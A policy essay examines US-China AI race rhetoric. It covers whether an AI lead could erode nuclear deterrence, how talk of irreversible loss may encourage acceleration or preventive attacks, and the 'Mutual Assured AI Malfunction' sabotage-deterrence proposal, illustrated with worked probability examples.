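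The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power by spreading a technology through their economies rather than by inventing it first. Wu Jiangxing made a similar argument in Chengdu. On this view, Americans who track the gap between the best models should instead track how widely each economy uses AI.

The Cipher Brief applies the idea to China, arguing that it is probably ahead in putting AI to use. It cites China's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 and the more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures are only suggestive, because a robot may contain very little AI and a download does not show that anyone's work improved. Kahl reached a similar view from his experience of government. He thought China was either much closer or ahead outside the race for the best model, and best placed in "turning bits into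 atoms", meaning the use of AI in physical production.

Armed forces also face delays in adopting AI. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model and its supplier, according to The Cipher Brief. Richard Danzig describes this delay when he compares an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Slow adoption does not by itself erase a lead, though. Suppose American companies develop a capability *L* months before Chinese ones, and the American armed forces take *a* months to put it into service while the Chinese take *c* months. The United States then has it in service *L* − (*a* − *c*) months before China. If both forces take three years, the American lead is still *L* months. If *L* is eight months and the Americans take fourteen months while the Chinese take six, the lead is gone. The argument therefore holds only if China adopts faster, and there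 is no good public measurement of how long the Chinese armed forces take.

AI may also speed up adoption. Electricity was slow to raise output partly because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. AI agents can already write software, and they could help connect new models to old systems, run certification tests and train staff. This would help the slower adopter most, because it has a longer delay to cut. In the example above, if AI cut both forces' delays by half, the United States would regain a four-month lead. AI would help less with decisions that are slow because people must agree on them, such as who is responsible when a weapon hits the wrong target.

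The Cipher Brief article's boldest claim is that AI has "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". This fairly describes how models have improved so far, but gradual improvement can still have sudden effects in a war, as in Pruet and colleagues' example of military planning.

The article also gives a reason to think that adoption could create a lasting lead. According to the article, China's industrial AI will shape how roughly 150 countries use the technology "for decades". A country that led in spreading AI might be as hard to dislodge as one that led in inventing it. If so, the sceptics' argument shifts the race from inventing AI to spreading it, but a government could still lose.

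### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons could protect a country that never caught up in AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment made this argument in Foreign Affairs and in a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They draw on Cold War theorists such as Thomas Schelling, who thought that in a dispute between nuclear powers, the side that cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war often wins, even if it is weaker. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's estimate, but the United States still can't force Russia to give up anything Russia considers vital.

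To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, stop its leaders from ordering a launch, or shoot down its missiles. Any one of these would be enough if it worked perfectly. Since that is unlikely, the attacker would have to combine them at almost the same time.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the sounds that travel far enough to be useful arrive distorted and mixed with the noise of shipping. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could help find them by combining data from thousands of sensors and underwater drones to pick out faint signs that people would miss. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It could also use AI to identify which of its own submarines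 are too noisy.

Missile launchers on trucks look more vulnerable. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can read, and China's public parades provide images for training a model to recognise its launchers. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search. But a defender can respond cheaply by building decoys, hanging nets over roads, and moving launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, although that would be extremely provocative.

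A state would attack command systems to stop its enemy's surviving weapons from being fired. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for better targeting to put them at risk, but the digital networks that connect leaders to their forces lack this protection. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyber attack on these networks perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A state worried about this can give orders in advance. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters with instructions for submarine commanders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

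Missile defences would have to stop whatever missiles were left. They are also the most visible part of the plan, because a state cannot build thousands of interceptors without its rivals noticing. Their task is also growing. Kahl described China's expansion of its nuclear forces as the most breathtaking of the present era, and Gabbard expected the number of missiles able to reach the United States to rise about fivefold by 2035.

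### Why the attacker needs near-certainty

A large submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine may lose dozens of cities. The table assumes that the defender has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker's success against each is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying any one target | Chance of destroying all 6 submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers |
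|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 74% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

Even if an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, at least one would probably survive. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may overstate the attacker's difficulty, because a new sensor that worked against one launcher might work against all of them. But if the defender had found a good decoy, the sensor might fail against all of them, and the attacker would learn this only after the war had begun.

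Adding cyber attacks and missile defences to a first strike helps the attacker less than one might expect. Suppose the defender has 500 warheads and the first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 25. If a cyber attack has an even chance of disabling the whole command network, there is still an even chance that all 25 will be launched. If missile defences would stop half of those, the attacker accepts an even chance that about a dozen nuclear weapons will explode on its territory.

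Engineers can test a sensor and practise on their own submarines, but no president could rehearse this whole attack, or try out the malware, against the real enemy. Lalwani doubts that an American president would believe an AI system's list of the locations of every Chinese weapon, or would act on it if he did.

Among recent writers, Govind Pimpale is the main opponent of the view that AI leads erode and deterrence holds. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Pimpale sets a lower requirement for such a strike than the sceptics do, writing in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the attacker must destroy "almost all" of the silos, launchers and submarines, so that the damage from retaliation is acceptable. Whether a strike could meet this requirement depends largely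 on how much damage the attacking government would accept. If it would tolerate losing no more than one city, the sceptics' calculation holds. If its leaders believed that a war was coming anyway, or that defeat in the AI race would be permanent, they might tolerate far more. Warnings that losing the race is permanent could therefore make a first strike look more acceptable.

Pimpale also expects AI to help design new weapons, whereas most of the countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe address improved versions of existing weapons. They admit that AI may invent methods nobody can anticipate. They rely on physics and on the defender's ability to respond, and responding takes time.

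### Losing confidence before losing the deterrent

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the attacker an advantage faster than the defender can adapt. If it does, the defender will face what he calls windows of vulnerability. These could open even when AI progress is fairly slow, if the defender's bureaucracy is slower. They would also be hard to see. Rivals would notice a navy filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice an intelligence agency using AI to get more out of data it already had.

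A hidden capability of this kind would be of little use for coercing a rival, because a threat works only if the other side believes it. Washington would have to show Beijing that it could find Chinese submarines, and Beijing would then start moving or protecting them. A state that kept the capability secret could still use it in a surprise attack, so secrecy makes war more dangerous.

Fear of a capability could do harm before any country had it. If Chinese leaders believed that AI was about to expose their submarines, they might put missiles on higher alert, let local commanders fire without further orders, or consider a preventive attack. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technologies can create incentives to strike first and affect how leaders think in a crisis. It adds that the threatened state may be able to use the same technologies to restore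 the balance.

This is the best reply to the argument from deterrence. Although nobody is likely to have a reliable disarming strike, peace depends on what both governments believe about each other's weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, but a government that no longer trusts its own capability may not stay calm. The reply is a reason to fear war, but it doesn't support the idea that the leader could dictate terms.

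### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical test of a large lead in a decisive technology. In 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. American intelligence expected the monopoly to last years longer than it did.

The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not give Washington control over Moscow. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift.

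The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear lead partly by copying. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, passed details of the American design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. Once the Soviet Union could build bombs, it did not need as many as the United States to make attacking it very risky.

Winter-Levy attributes American restraint mainly to politics. Leaders doubted that the public would tolerate a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. Another reason was that the early arsenal held only a few dozen bombs, which might not have defeated so large a country. He adds that technological superiority does not translate easily into political control, citing later American losses to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

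The American atomic monopoly differed from a lead in AI in ways that support each side of the present debate. Atomic bombs did not help American physicists make discoveries faster, so the monopoly provides no evidence about a lead that reinforces itself. The Soviet Union could also stop worrying about parity once it had enough bombs to retaliate, while a follower in AI might have to match one advance after another. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945 to deter an American attack, and China now has hundreds. An American government that wanted to exploit a lead in AI would therefore face a far more dangerous opponent than Truman did.

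The case also shows only that one group of leaders chose not to use a temporary lead to secure a permanent one. With a larger arsenal they might have been able to do so, and other leaders might choose differently.

### Where the sceptics are weakest

Deterrence is a strong answer to the claim that a leader in AI could disarm its rival. The attacker would need several difficult things to work together, without a rehearsal, against an enemy with cheap countermeasures. Copying would also give the defender similar tools, and slow adoption would give it more time. If AI produced a new way to find submarines before the defender could respond, this answer would be in doubt, but the attacker would still have to build and deploy the equipment.

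The main argument against the claim that a lead will compound until nobody can catch up is that rivals can copy the leader. The measured gaps between American and Chinese models are evidence that no such lead has emerged yet, but they could widen if American companies stopped selling their best models or if Chinese companies ran short of chips. Nuclear deterrence would not prevent a lasting economic lead, because a country with a secure arsenal could be safe from conquest and still become permanently poorer and less influential than its rival. Russia's nuclear weapons, for example, have not made its economy competitive with America's.

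The sceptics have least to say about a leader that uses a short lead to hold its rival back. A cyber attack on data centres needs no new factories and little adoption of AI, and an eight-month lead might be long enough to carry one out. The victim would have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them over damaged computers might not be credible. Schelling's reasoning suggests that deterrence might still hold, because a government that thought its survival was at stake would run enormous risks to stop the sabotage. The attacker would have to guess when the victim would start to think that.

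## The argument that the rhetoric justifies acceleration

Sceptics question whether a lead in AI would last. Other critics argue that talk of strategic surprise and irreversible advantage serves to justify accelerationist policy.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to study this rhetoric. They considered its risks separately from those of an actual race, in which competitors might cut corners on safety or come into conflict. Rhetoric could do harm even if nobody were racing, for example if a government dropped a safety rule because it wrongly thought a rival was about to overtake it. But they also thought the rhetoric had some basis, noting that research groups were already competing for a limited pool of talented people and that China had announced ambitions for global leadership.

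Critics of talk of an AI race often fail to separate the complaint that the warnings are false from the complaint that they have bad effects. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because whether a warning is true doesn't determine whether it does harm.

### Whether there is a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, makes both complaints. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he calls the story that the US and China are racing for global dominance largely "a fiction". A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. In his view, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

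There is decent evidence that China is not racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author has co-written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that China's main AI plan does not mention either one. The latest Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not concentrated its computing power in one place. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI.

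"Fiction" is too strong a word for the warnings about AI-accelerated science. A country can make an unexpected discovery without aiming at AGI, and Chinese officials have promoted AI for science since 2023, partly for competitive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence against the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build one decisive AI system has little bearing on what a Chinese materials laboratory might discover.

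Other critics object to the "arms race" label. Paul Scharre's Foreign Affairs essay *Killer Apps*, as summarised by CNAS (2019), argued that the real danger was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush unsafe systems into use, rather than that any country would fall behind. He followed it in 2021 with an article, *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that AI is not a weapon and that it is unclear how anyone would measure who is ahead.

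Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that the space race could be won by landing on the Moon, whereas competition in AI has no such endpoint. They think an American lead in AI is worth having, but no more so than a lead in any other global industry. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very fine circuits, have lasted for decades. They attribute this to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than software. This concession matters for AI because the most advanced AI chips depend on that kind of lithography.

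### From permanent loss to haste

The charge that rhetoric justifies acceleration is easier to test as a series of steps:

1. Someone describes losing to China as permanent.
2. Compared with a permanent loss, any cost of going faster looks small.
3. People who ask for caution therefore seem to be helping China.
4. Nobody has to show that the loss is coming, because proof would arrive too late.

Lin and Stewart's newsletter on escape velocity contains most of this argument. They write that the first country to get there "will not be caught". Then, in a section called "The Danger of Hesitancy", they call "what could go wrong?" a reasonable question but the wrong one to organise the debate around. They warn that Americans may learn the harm of caution only "when someone else reaches escape velocity first". They do not accuse cautious people of helping China, though.

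Some people who want faster AI development do not believe that losing the race would be permanent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. That is a commercial goal, and a government could pursue it at full speed without believing that falling behind would be permanent. The critique fits Silicon Valley better. An analyst of Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute found Silicon Valley's views easier to understand after learning the term "decisive strategic advantage", but doubted that anyone could gain one.

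The prospect of a permanent advantage is also a weaker reason to race than it seems. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country could win, and that it might not be the United States.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a month of extra speed is always worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight. Abiri argues that this view assumes that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that rules seriously slow developers down, and that the extra speed would make the country safer overall. As with the expected-cost argument for speed, the prospect of an enormous loss supports this view only if delay makes that loss more likely.

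Abiri rejects all three assumptions, but his evidence is uneven. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but public tests tend to understate that gap. He argues that rules need not slow innovation by citing research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Pollution limits are a poor guide to the effects of a law that makes a company test a model for months before releasing it. Still, Abiri needs to refute only one assumption, because the Regulation Sacrifice depends on all three.

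Industry-funded campaigns have portrayed caution about AI as help for China. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. The head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, responded that Chinese propaganda was meant to stop Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Transformer reports both cases.

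Almost any delay could help a rival a little, so the accusation that a rule helps China is rarely quite false. But it applies equally to every rule. A serious version would estimate how many weeks the tests in SB 1047 would take and what Chinese developers could do in that time. Companies have also used the argument on issues that have little to do with military danger. Mark Zuckerberg used it before the Senate in 2018 when discussing limits on facial recognition, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has used it about copyright. The argument also tends to assume that China has no such rules, but the Chinese government reviews AI models before their public release, according to The Cipher Brief.

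It is often sensible to act before there is proof. The US Navy, for example, would want years of warning before a rival could locate every American submarine. But people who fear losing control of AI can make the same argument for acting on their warnings, so an official who prefers speed still needs evidence that defeat by a rival is the greater danger.

### When silence is evidence

Generous and colleagues argue that the absence of public breakthroughs should not reassure anyone, because other countries would keep any breakthroughs secret. Critics can fairly ask whether any observation would count against this claim. The answer depends on how likely it is that a real breakthrough would stay hidden.

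Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival has made a particular breakthrough, and a probability *h* that such a breakthrough would leave no public sign. Assume that without a breakthrough there would be no sign. By Bayes' rule, after seeing no sign, the analyst should put the probability of a breakthrough at *ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*).

| Chance that a real breakthrough stays hidden | New estimate, starting from 10% | New estimate, starting from 50% |
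|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 17% |

Generous and colleagues are nearly right about a codebreaking algorithm, which could stay on one computer. Silence is better evidence against a submarine-tracking network, which a navy would have to spread across an ocean. Silence also becomes stronger evidence as time passes. If a secret has a 20 per cent chance of coming out each year, it has only a 33 per cent chance of surviving five years. Five years of silence should therefore lower a 10 per cent estimate that a secret breakthrough exists to about 3.5 per cent. This applies only to breakthroughs made at least five years ago, so a newer one could still be hidden.

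Silence is also stronger evidence against many breakthroughs than against one. If each has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, ten would all stay secret about 35 per cent of the time, and fifty about 0.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that each secret leaks independently, whereas one very secure programme might hide all fifty. But anyone who claims that AI is already producing many military discoveries has to explain why none has become public.

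In these calculations, silence either lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged. If the estimate is unchanged, the analyst needs some other reason for having started at 10 per cent instead of 1, such as measurements of AI's contribution to open science. Generous and colleagues do not claim that silence is a bad sign, although a worried reader could easily think they do.

The proposed AI Factory would look for such discoveries directly. A search that found nothing would be informative only if the laboratory knew how often its agents found what was there to be found. It could measure this by giving the agents only the open literature and counting how many classified, unpublished discoveries they reproduced. If they reproduced 60 per cent, a fruitless search for a weakness in American submarines would lower an estimated 10 per cent chance that one exists to about 4 per cent. If they reproduced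 5 per cent, the same search would hardly change the estimate.

### Threat inflation in warnings about AI

A warning is inflated if it goes beyond the evidence the speaker had at the time. An official with good reasons to put the chance of a disastrous surprise at 5 per cent does not inflate the threat by reporting that figure, even if the surprise never comes. Saying on the same evidence that the surprise is coming would inflate the threat, whether or not it then came.

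Exaggeration about AI often concerns how long a loss would last. For example, someone argues that a rival might get ahead, then calls the lead permanent without further argument. Lin and Stewart do this when they call compounding returns predictable. Figures can also increase when people repeat them, as the Los Alamos estimate of cheap machine attempts did in a news report.

In a more troubling case, reported by The New Yorker and repeated by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One unnamed official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch," but that is a single opinion, and Altman may have believed what he said. China did publish a national plan that year to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it was a public plan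 for a whole industry, which is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

People can inflate threats sincerely. Abiri cites a 2009 essay on "hawkish biases", in which Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon document a systematic leaning towards competitive strategies. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures, too, can lock states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need does.

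### Who benefits from the warnings

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls the idea of an AI arms race between the US and China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. The institute had earlier said that industry and national security figures were using the race to resist competition and privacy rules and to win state support for large-scale AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the prospect of global dominance helps private companies shape policy to entrench their control, despite doubts about whether AGI is feasible.

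There is plenty of money at stake. Transformer lists some of it:

- Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022.
- Palantir, whose chief executive says America must "dominate" in AI, has won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal.
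- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Aschenbrenner's fund shows how hard it is to judge motives. He may have written the essays to attract investors, or he may have invested according to what he already believed would happen.

The weapons scientists have interests too. Two Los Alamos offices funded the paper by Generous and colleagues, and two of its three authors worked in those offices. According to the paper, senior people in government were then discussing whether to make a national investment in the area. A partnership that exists to "build the case" for American leadership in AI-enabled discovery co-hosted the workshop that Lin and Stewart describe. Some participants complained of "China fatigue" and said that advocates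 should not assume that competition with China would be a sufficient argument. Any campaigners would discuss how to persuade people, but this discussion shows that the choice of argument was partly tactical.

An interest of this kind makes a warning given without evidence less informative. Suppose a contractor would warn Congress 95 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise a 10 per cent estimate of the probability that the danger is real to only 10.5 per cent. Suppose someone with nothing to gain would give the same warning 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 5 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing it from them should raise the 10 per cent estimate to about 53 per cent.

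A speaker's stake in the outcome does not make their argument wrong. An estimate that a thousand attempts at a factoring algorithm cost $300, for example, is equally accurate whoever makes it. An interested party may also be the only one who knows the facts, since people without a stake in nuclear weapons rarely know how long it takes to modify one. So it makes sense to check the reasoning and the figures, and to give little weight to the speaker's confidence.

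Companies that share a fear of China also disagree about policy. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each position suits the company that holds it, which is a reason for suspicion, but they cannot both follow from the same warning.

Critics also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has close links with Anthropic and also funded two of the research centres whose ideas shaped President Biden's policy of holding China back.

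### Replies to the critics

States have surprised one another, and GCHQ's years of silence about public-key cryptography show that a discovery can stay secret. A warning issued only after proof would often be useless. Those who warn can also argue that governments usually do too little. Generous and colleagues describe a "deep reluctance" to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise, and they admit that their warnings have so far been ineffective. The Defense Science Board's history of neglected forecasts also supports the claim about governments.

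That history gives honest people a reason to exaggerate. If everyone exaggerates, officials hear hundreds of alarming forecasts and are no better at choosing between them. A warning with a rough probability, a date and a sign to watch for would be more useful, and easier to criticise if it turned out wrong.

The critics also accept some of the concerns behind the rhetoric. Abiri agrees that AI poses real security problems, and Arbel and Tokson think the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. In the Bennett School of Public Policy collection, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro warns that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology.

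Several of those who warn of strategic surprise, including Generous and colleagues, are also open to international agreements, so believing in it need not lead to acceleration. Their openness may not reveal much about their priorities, though. When Generous and colleagues list what the national laboratories can do now, they name clearer communication about threats, the AI Factory and new ways of working with AI rather than agreements, although laboratories cannot negotiate treaties.

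### True warnings with bad effects

A warning that a rival is close to a breakthrough can be true even if the person giving it wants a contract. A critic can still object to the effect of a true warning. Arbel and Tokson's objection, which does not depend on how far ahead China is, is that the idea of a race cuts short the weighing of costs and benefits that governments apply to drugs, cars and power stations.

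Critics who argue that the rhetoric justifies acceleration have to say what an official who believes the warning should do. If the official keeps quiet, the public and its representatives cannot judge the policy. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked instead for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. An official could, for example, tell Congress that a rival may find a way to detect American submarines and ask for money to protect them, without saying that America must win a race.

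Talk of a race can also influence debate in China. Transformer reported that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, just after the American government had declared itself in a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant said the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is a single remark, and China's government has its own reasons for wanting AI. But if race talk did push China into racing, Americans could cite China's behaviour as proof that they had been right from the start. Critics who had relied on China's lack of interest in a race would lose their main argument, even though the American warnings had helped cause the race.

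## The argument that racing makes the danger worse

Many critics of talk about an AI race doubt that China is racing, or that a lead would last. Others accept that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage and think this is the best reason not to race for it. They argue that a rival would have a strong reason to stop the likely winner, and that a system that could defeat any army would be very hard to control.

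### Why a weaker state might attack

Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or launch a preventive attack on the leader's AI programme. If gains from AI are gradual, war would harm the lagging country more than falling behind would, but if they are abrupt and quickly decisive, it may prefer war now to greater harm later.

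They give no figures, but invented numbers can illustrate the choice of whether to attack. Suppose the weaker state values parity at 50, falling behind gradually at 35 and falling behind abruptly at 5. An attack has an 80 per cent chance of restoring parity, but it subtracts 30 from the value of either outcome. If the attack fails, the state falls behind anyway.

| How gains arrive | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
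|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 35 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 35 − 30 = 17 |
| Abruptly | 5 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 − 30 = 11 |

The weaker state should wait in the gradual case and attack in the abrupt one, but its leaders would not know in advance which case they faced. If they think the probability of abrupt gains is *q*, waiting is worth 35 − 30*q* and attacking is worth 17 − 6*q*, so attacking is better when *q* is above 0.75.

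Talk of irreversible loss can therefore be dangerous even if it is false. Suppose gains will really be gradual, but Chinese leaders think there is an even chance that they will be abrupt. Waiting is then worth 20 to them and attacking 14, so they wait. If American warnings raise their estimate to 80 per cent, waiting is worth 11 and attacking 12.2, so attacking becomes slightly better and they start a war. Because gains are in fact gradual, the war is worth only 17 to them, and waiting would have been worth 35.

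Speeches alone would probably not move a government that far. But when Bessent says there is no day after tomorrow if China wins, Chinese leaders may reasonably wonder what an American victory would mean for them.

In the example, the speed of the gains matters only because it determines how badly off the loser ends up. A lead that grew slowly but could never be closed might also leave the weaker state with only 5, and that state would have years to see it coming. If Chinese leaders believed in escape velocity as Lin and Stewart describe it, they would have both a reason to attack and time to prepare.

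The result also depends on the attack's cost and chance of success. The weaker state can lose at most 45 by waiting, so an attack that costs more than 36 is never worthwhile, however sure its leaders are that gains will be abrupt. An attack that costs 30 is not worthwhile either if its chance of working is less than two in three. The cost could easily be higher against a nuclear power, since a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war that the attacker valued at −1,000 would add 50.

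A deal is also possible. A state that expects abrupt gains would get only 11 from attacking, so it should prefer any agreement worth more than that, even if the agreement left it well short of parity. But it would have to trust the leader to keep the agreement once the leader had the power to ignore it.

The example applies equally to the United States. An American government that expected China to reach AGI first, and thought the loss would be permanent, would have the same reason to consider force. Nobody knows the real values for either side. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) points out that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

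### How likely a preventive attack is

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

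They think this could change if one side's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. A government might then risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. They think the United States was prepared to do the same during the Cuban missile crisis. Disbelief in superintelligence therefore lowers the risk of a preventive war, but it also makes governments less likely to prepare for losing control of AI.

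A race could also lead to a war that neither side had planned. Governments can count missiles much more easily than they can measure AI, so each might think it was stronger. One might enter a crisis unaware that the other had already broken into its networks. A state that was losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues see a precedent for this in the Soviet "dead hand" system. A race would make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

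### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for superintelligence would tempt rivals into preventive attacks, and it cites two Cold War examples of such thinking. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive who warned Congress about Chinese spending on AI.

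*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will sabotage any project that aims at a monopoly on superintelligence. They would feel threatened because the project's owner could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A state that expected sabotage would not make the attempt. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and holds that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

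A rival would probably start by spying on developers. It might then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack data centres and their power supplies, first with cyber weapons and then with missiles, and finally widen the war. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by moving its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

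They want governments to maintain this balance deliberately. Each side should state how it would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also propose formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

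They still want the United States to compete, by making its own advanced chips and adopting AI weapons. They mainly oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence, like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in 2024. They expect satellites to find the site of such a programme easily, and they note that many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese citizens. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and because nobody could verify that others had stopped.

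### Detection, escalation and red lines

A state can only sabotage a project it has found. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for a rival to see. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that superintelligence will need enormous sites, and that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. This is a good answer for now, but it will get weaker if better algorithms reduce the computing power such a project needs.

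Sabotage is also a milder threat than nuclear retaliation. If a rival has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a project in time and an 80 per cent chance of stopping it once detected, the project still has a 44 per cent chance of surviving. A state that lost a training run could also try again, which it could not do after losing a nuclear war. If each attempt faced the same odds independently, three attempts would give the state an 82 per cent chance of completing at least one.

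Secrecy is also a problem for the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may not suspect sabotage. But a victim who doesn't know about the sabotage can't learn from it that rivals are ready to attack. Mistaking an ordinary failure for sabotage is more dangerous in a crisis, because a government might blame its rival and retaliate.

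Covert attacks are less likely than missiles to start a war, but more tempting. In the earlier example, suppose the weaker state can use a covert cyberattack that reduces its payoff by only 5 and has an even chance of restoring parity. Sabotage is then worth 37.5 and waiting only 35, even if gains are gradual. The weaker state would have a reason to sabotage ordinary AI progress, and only fear of retaliation would hold it back. If each side answered sabotage with more sabotage, they could escalate from hacking to missiles without either intending to.

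Clear red lines are therefore important, but it is hard to say where they should be. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. Anthropic has described AI taking over its development work gradually, so there may be no single day on which a company crosses that line. A data centre might also serve customers in the morning and run research agents at night. Inspections could help a rival tell the difference, but they would have to be frequent and intrusive.

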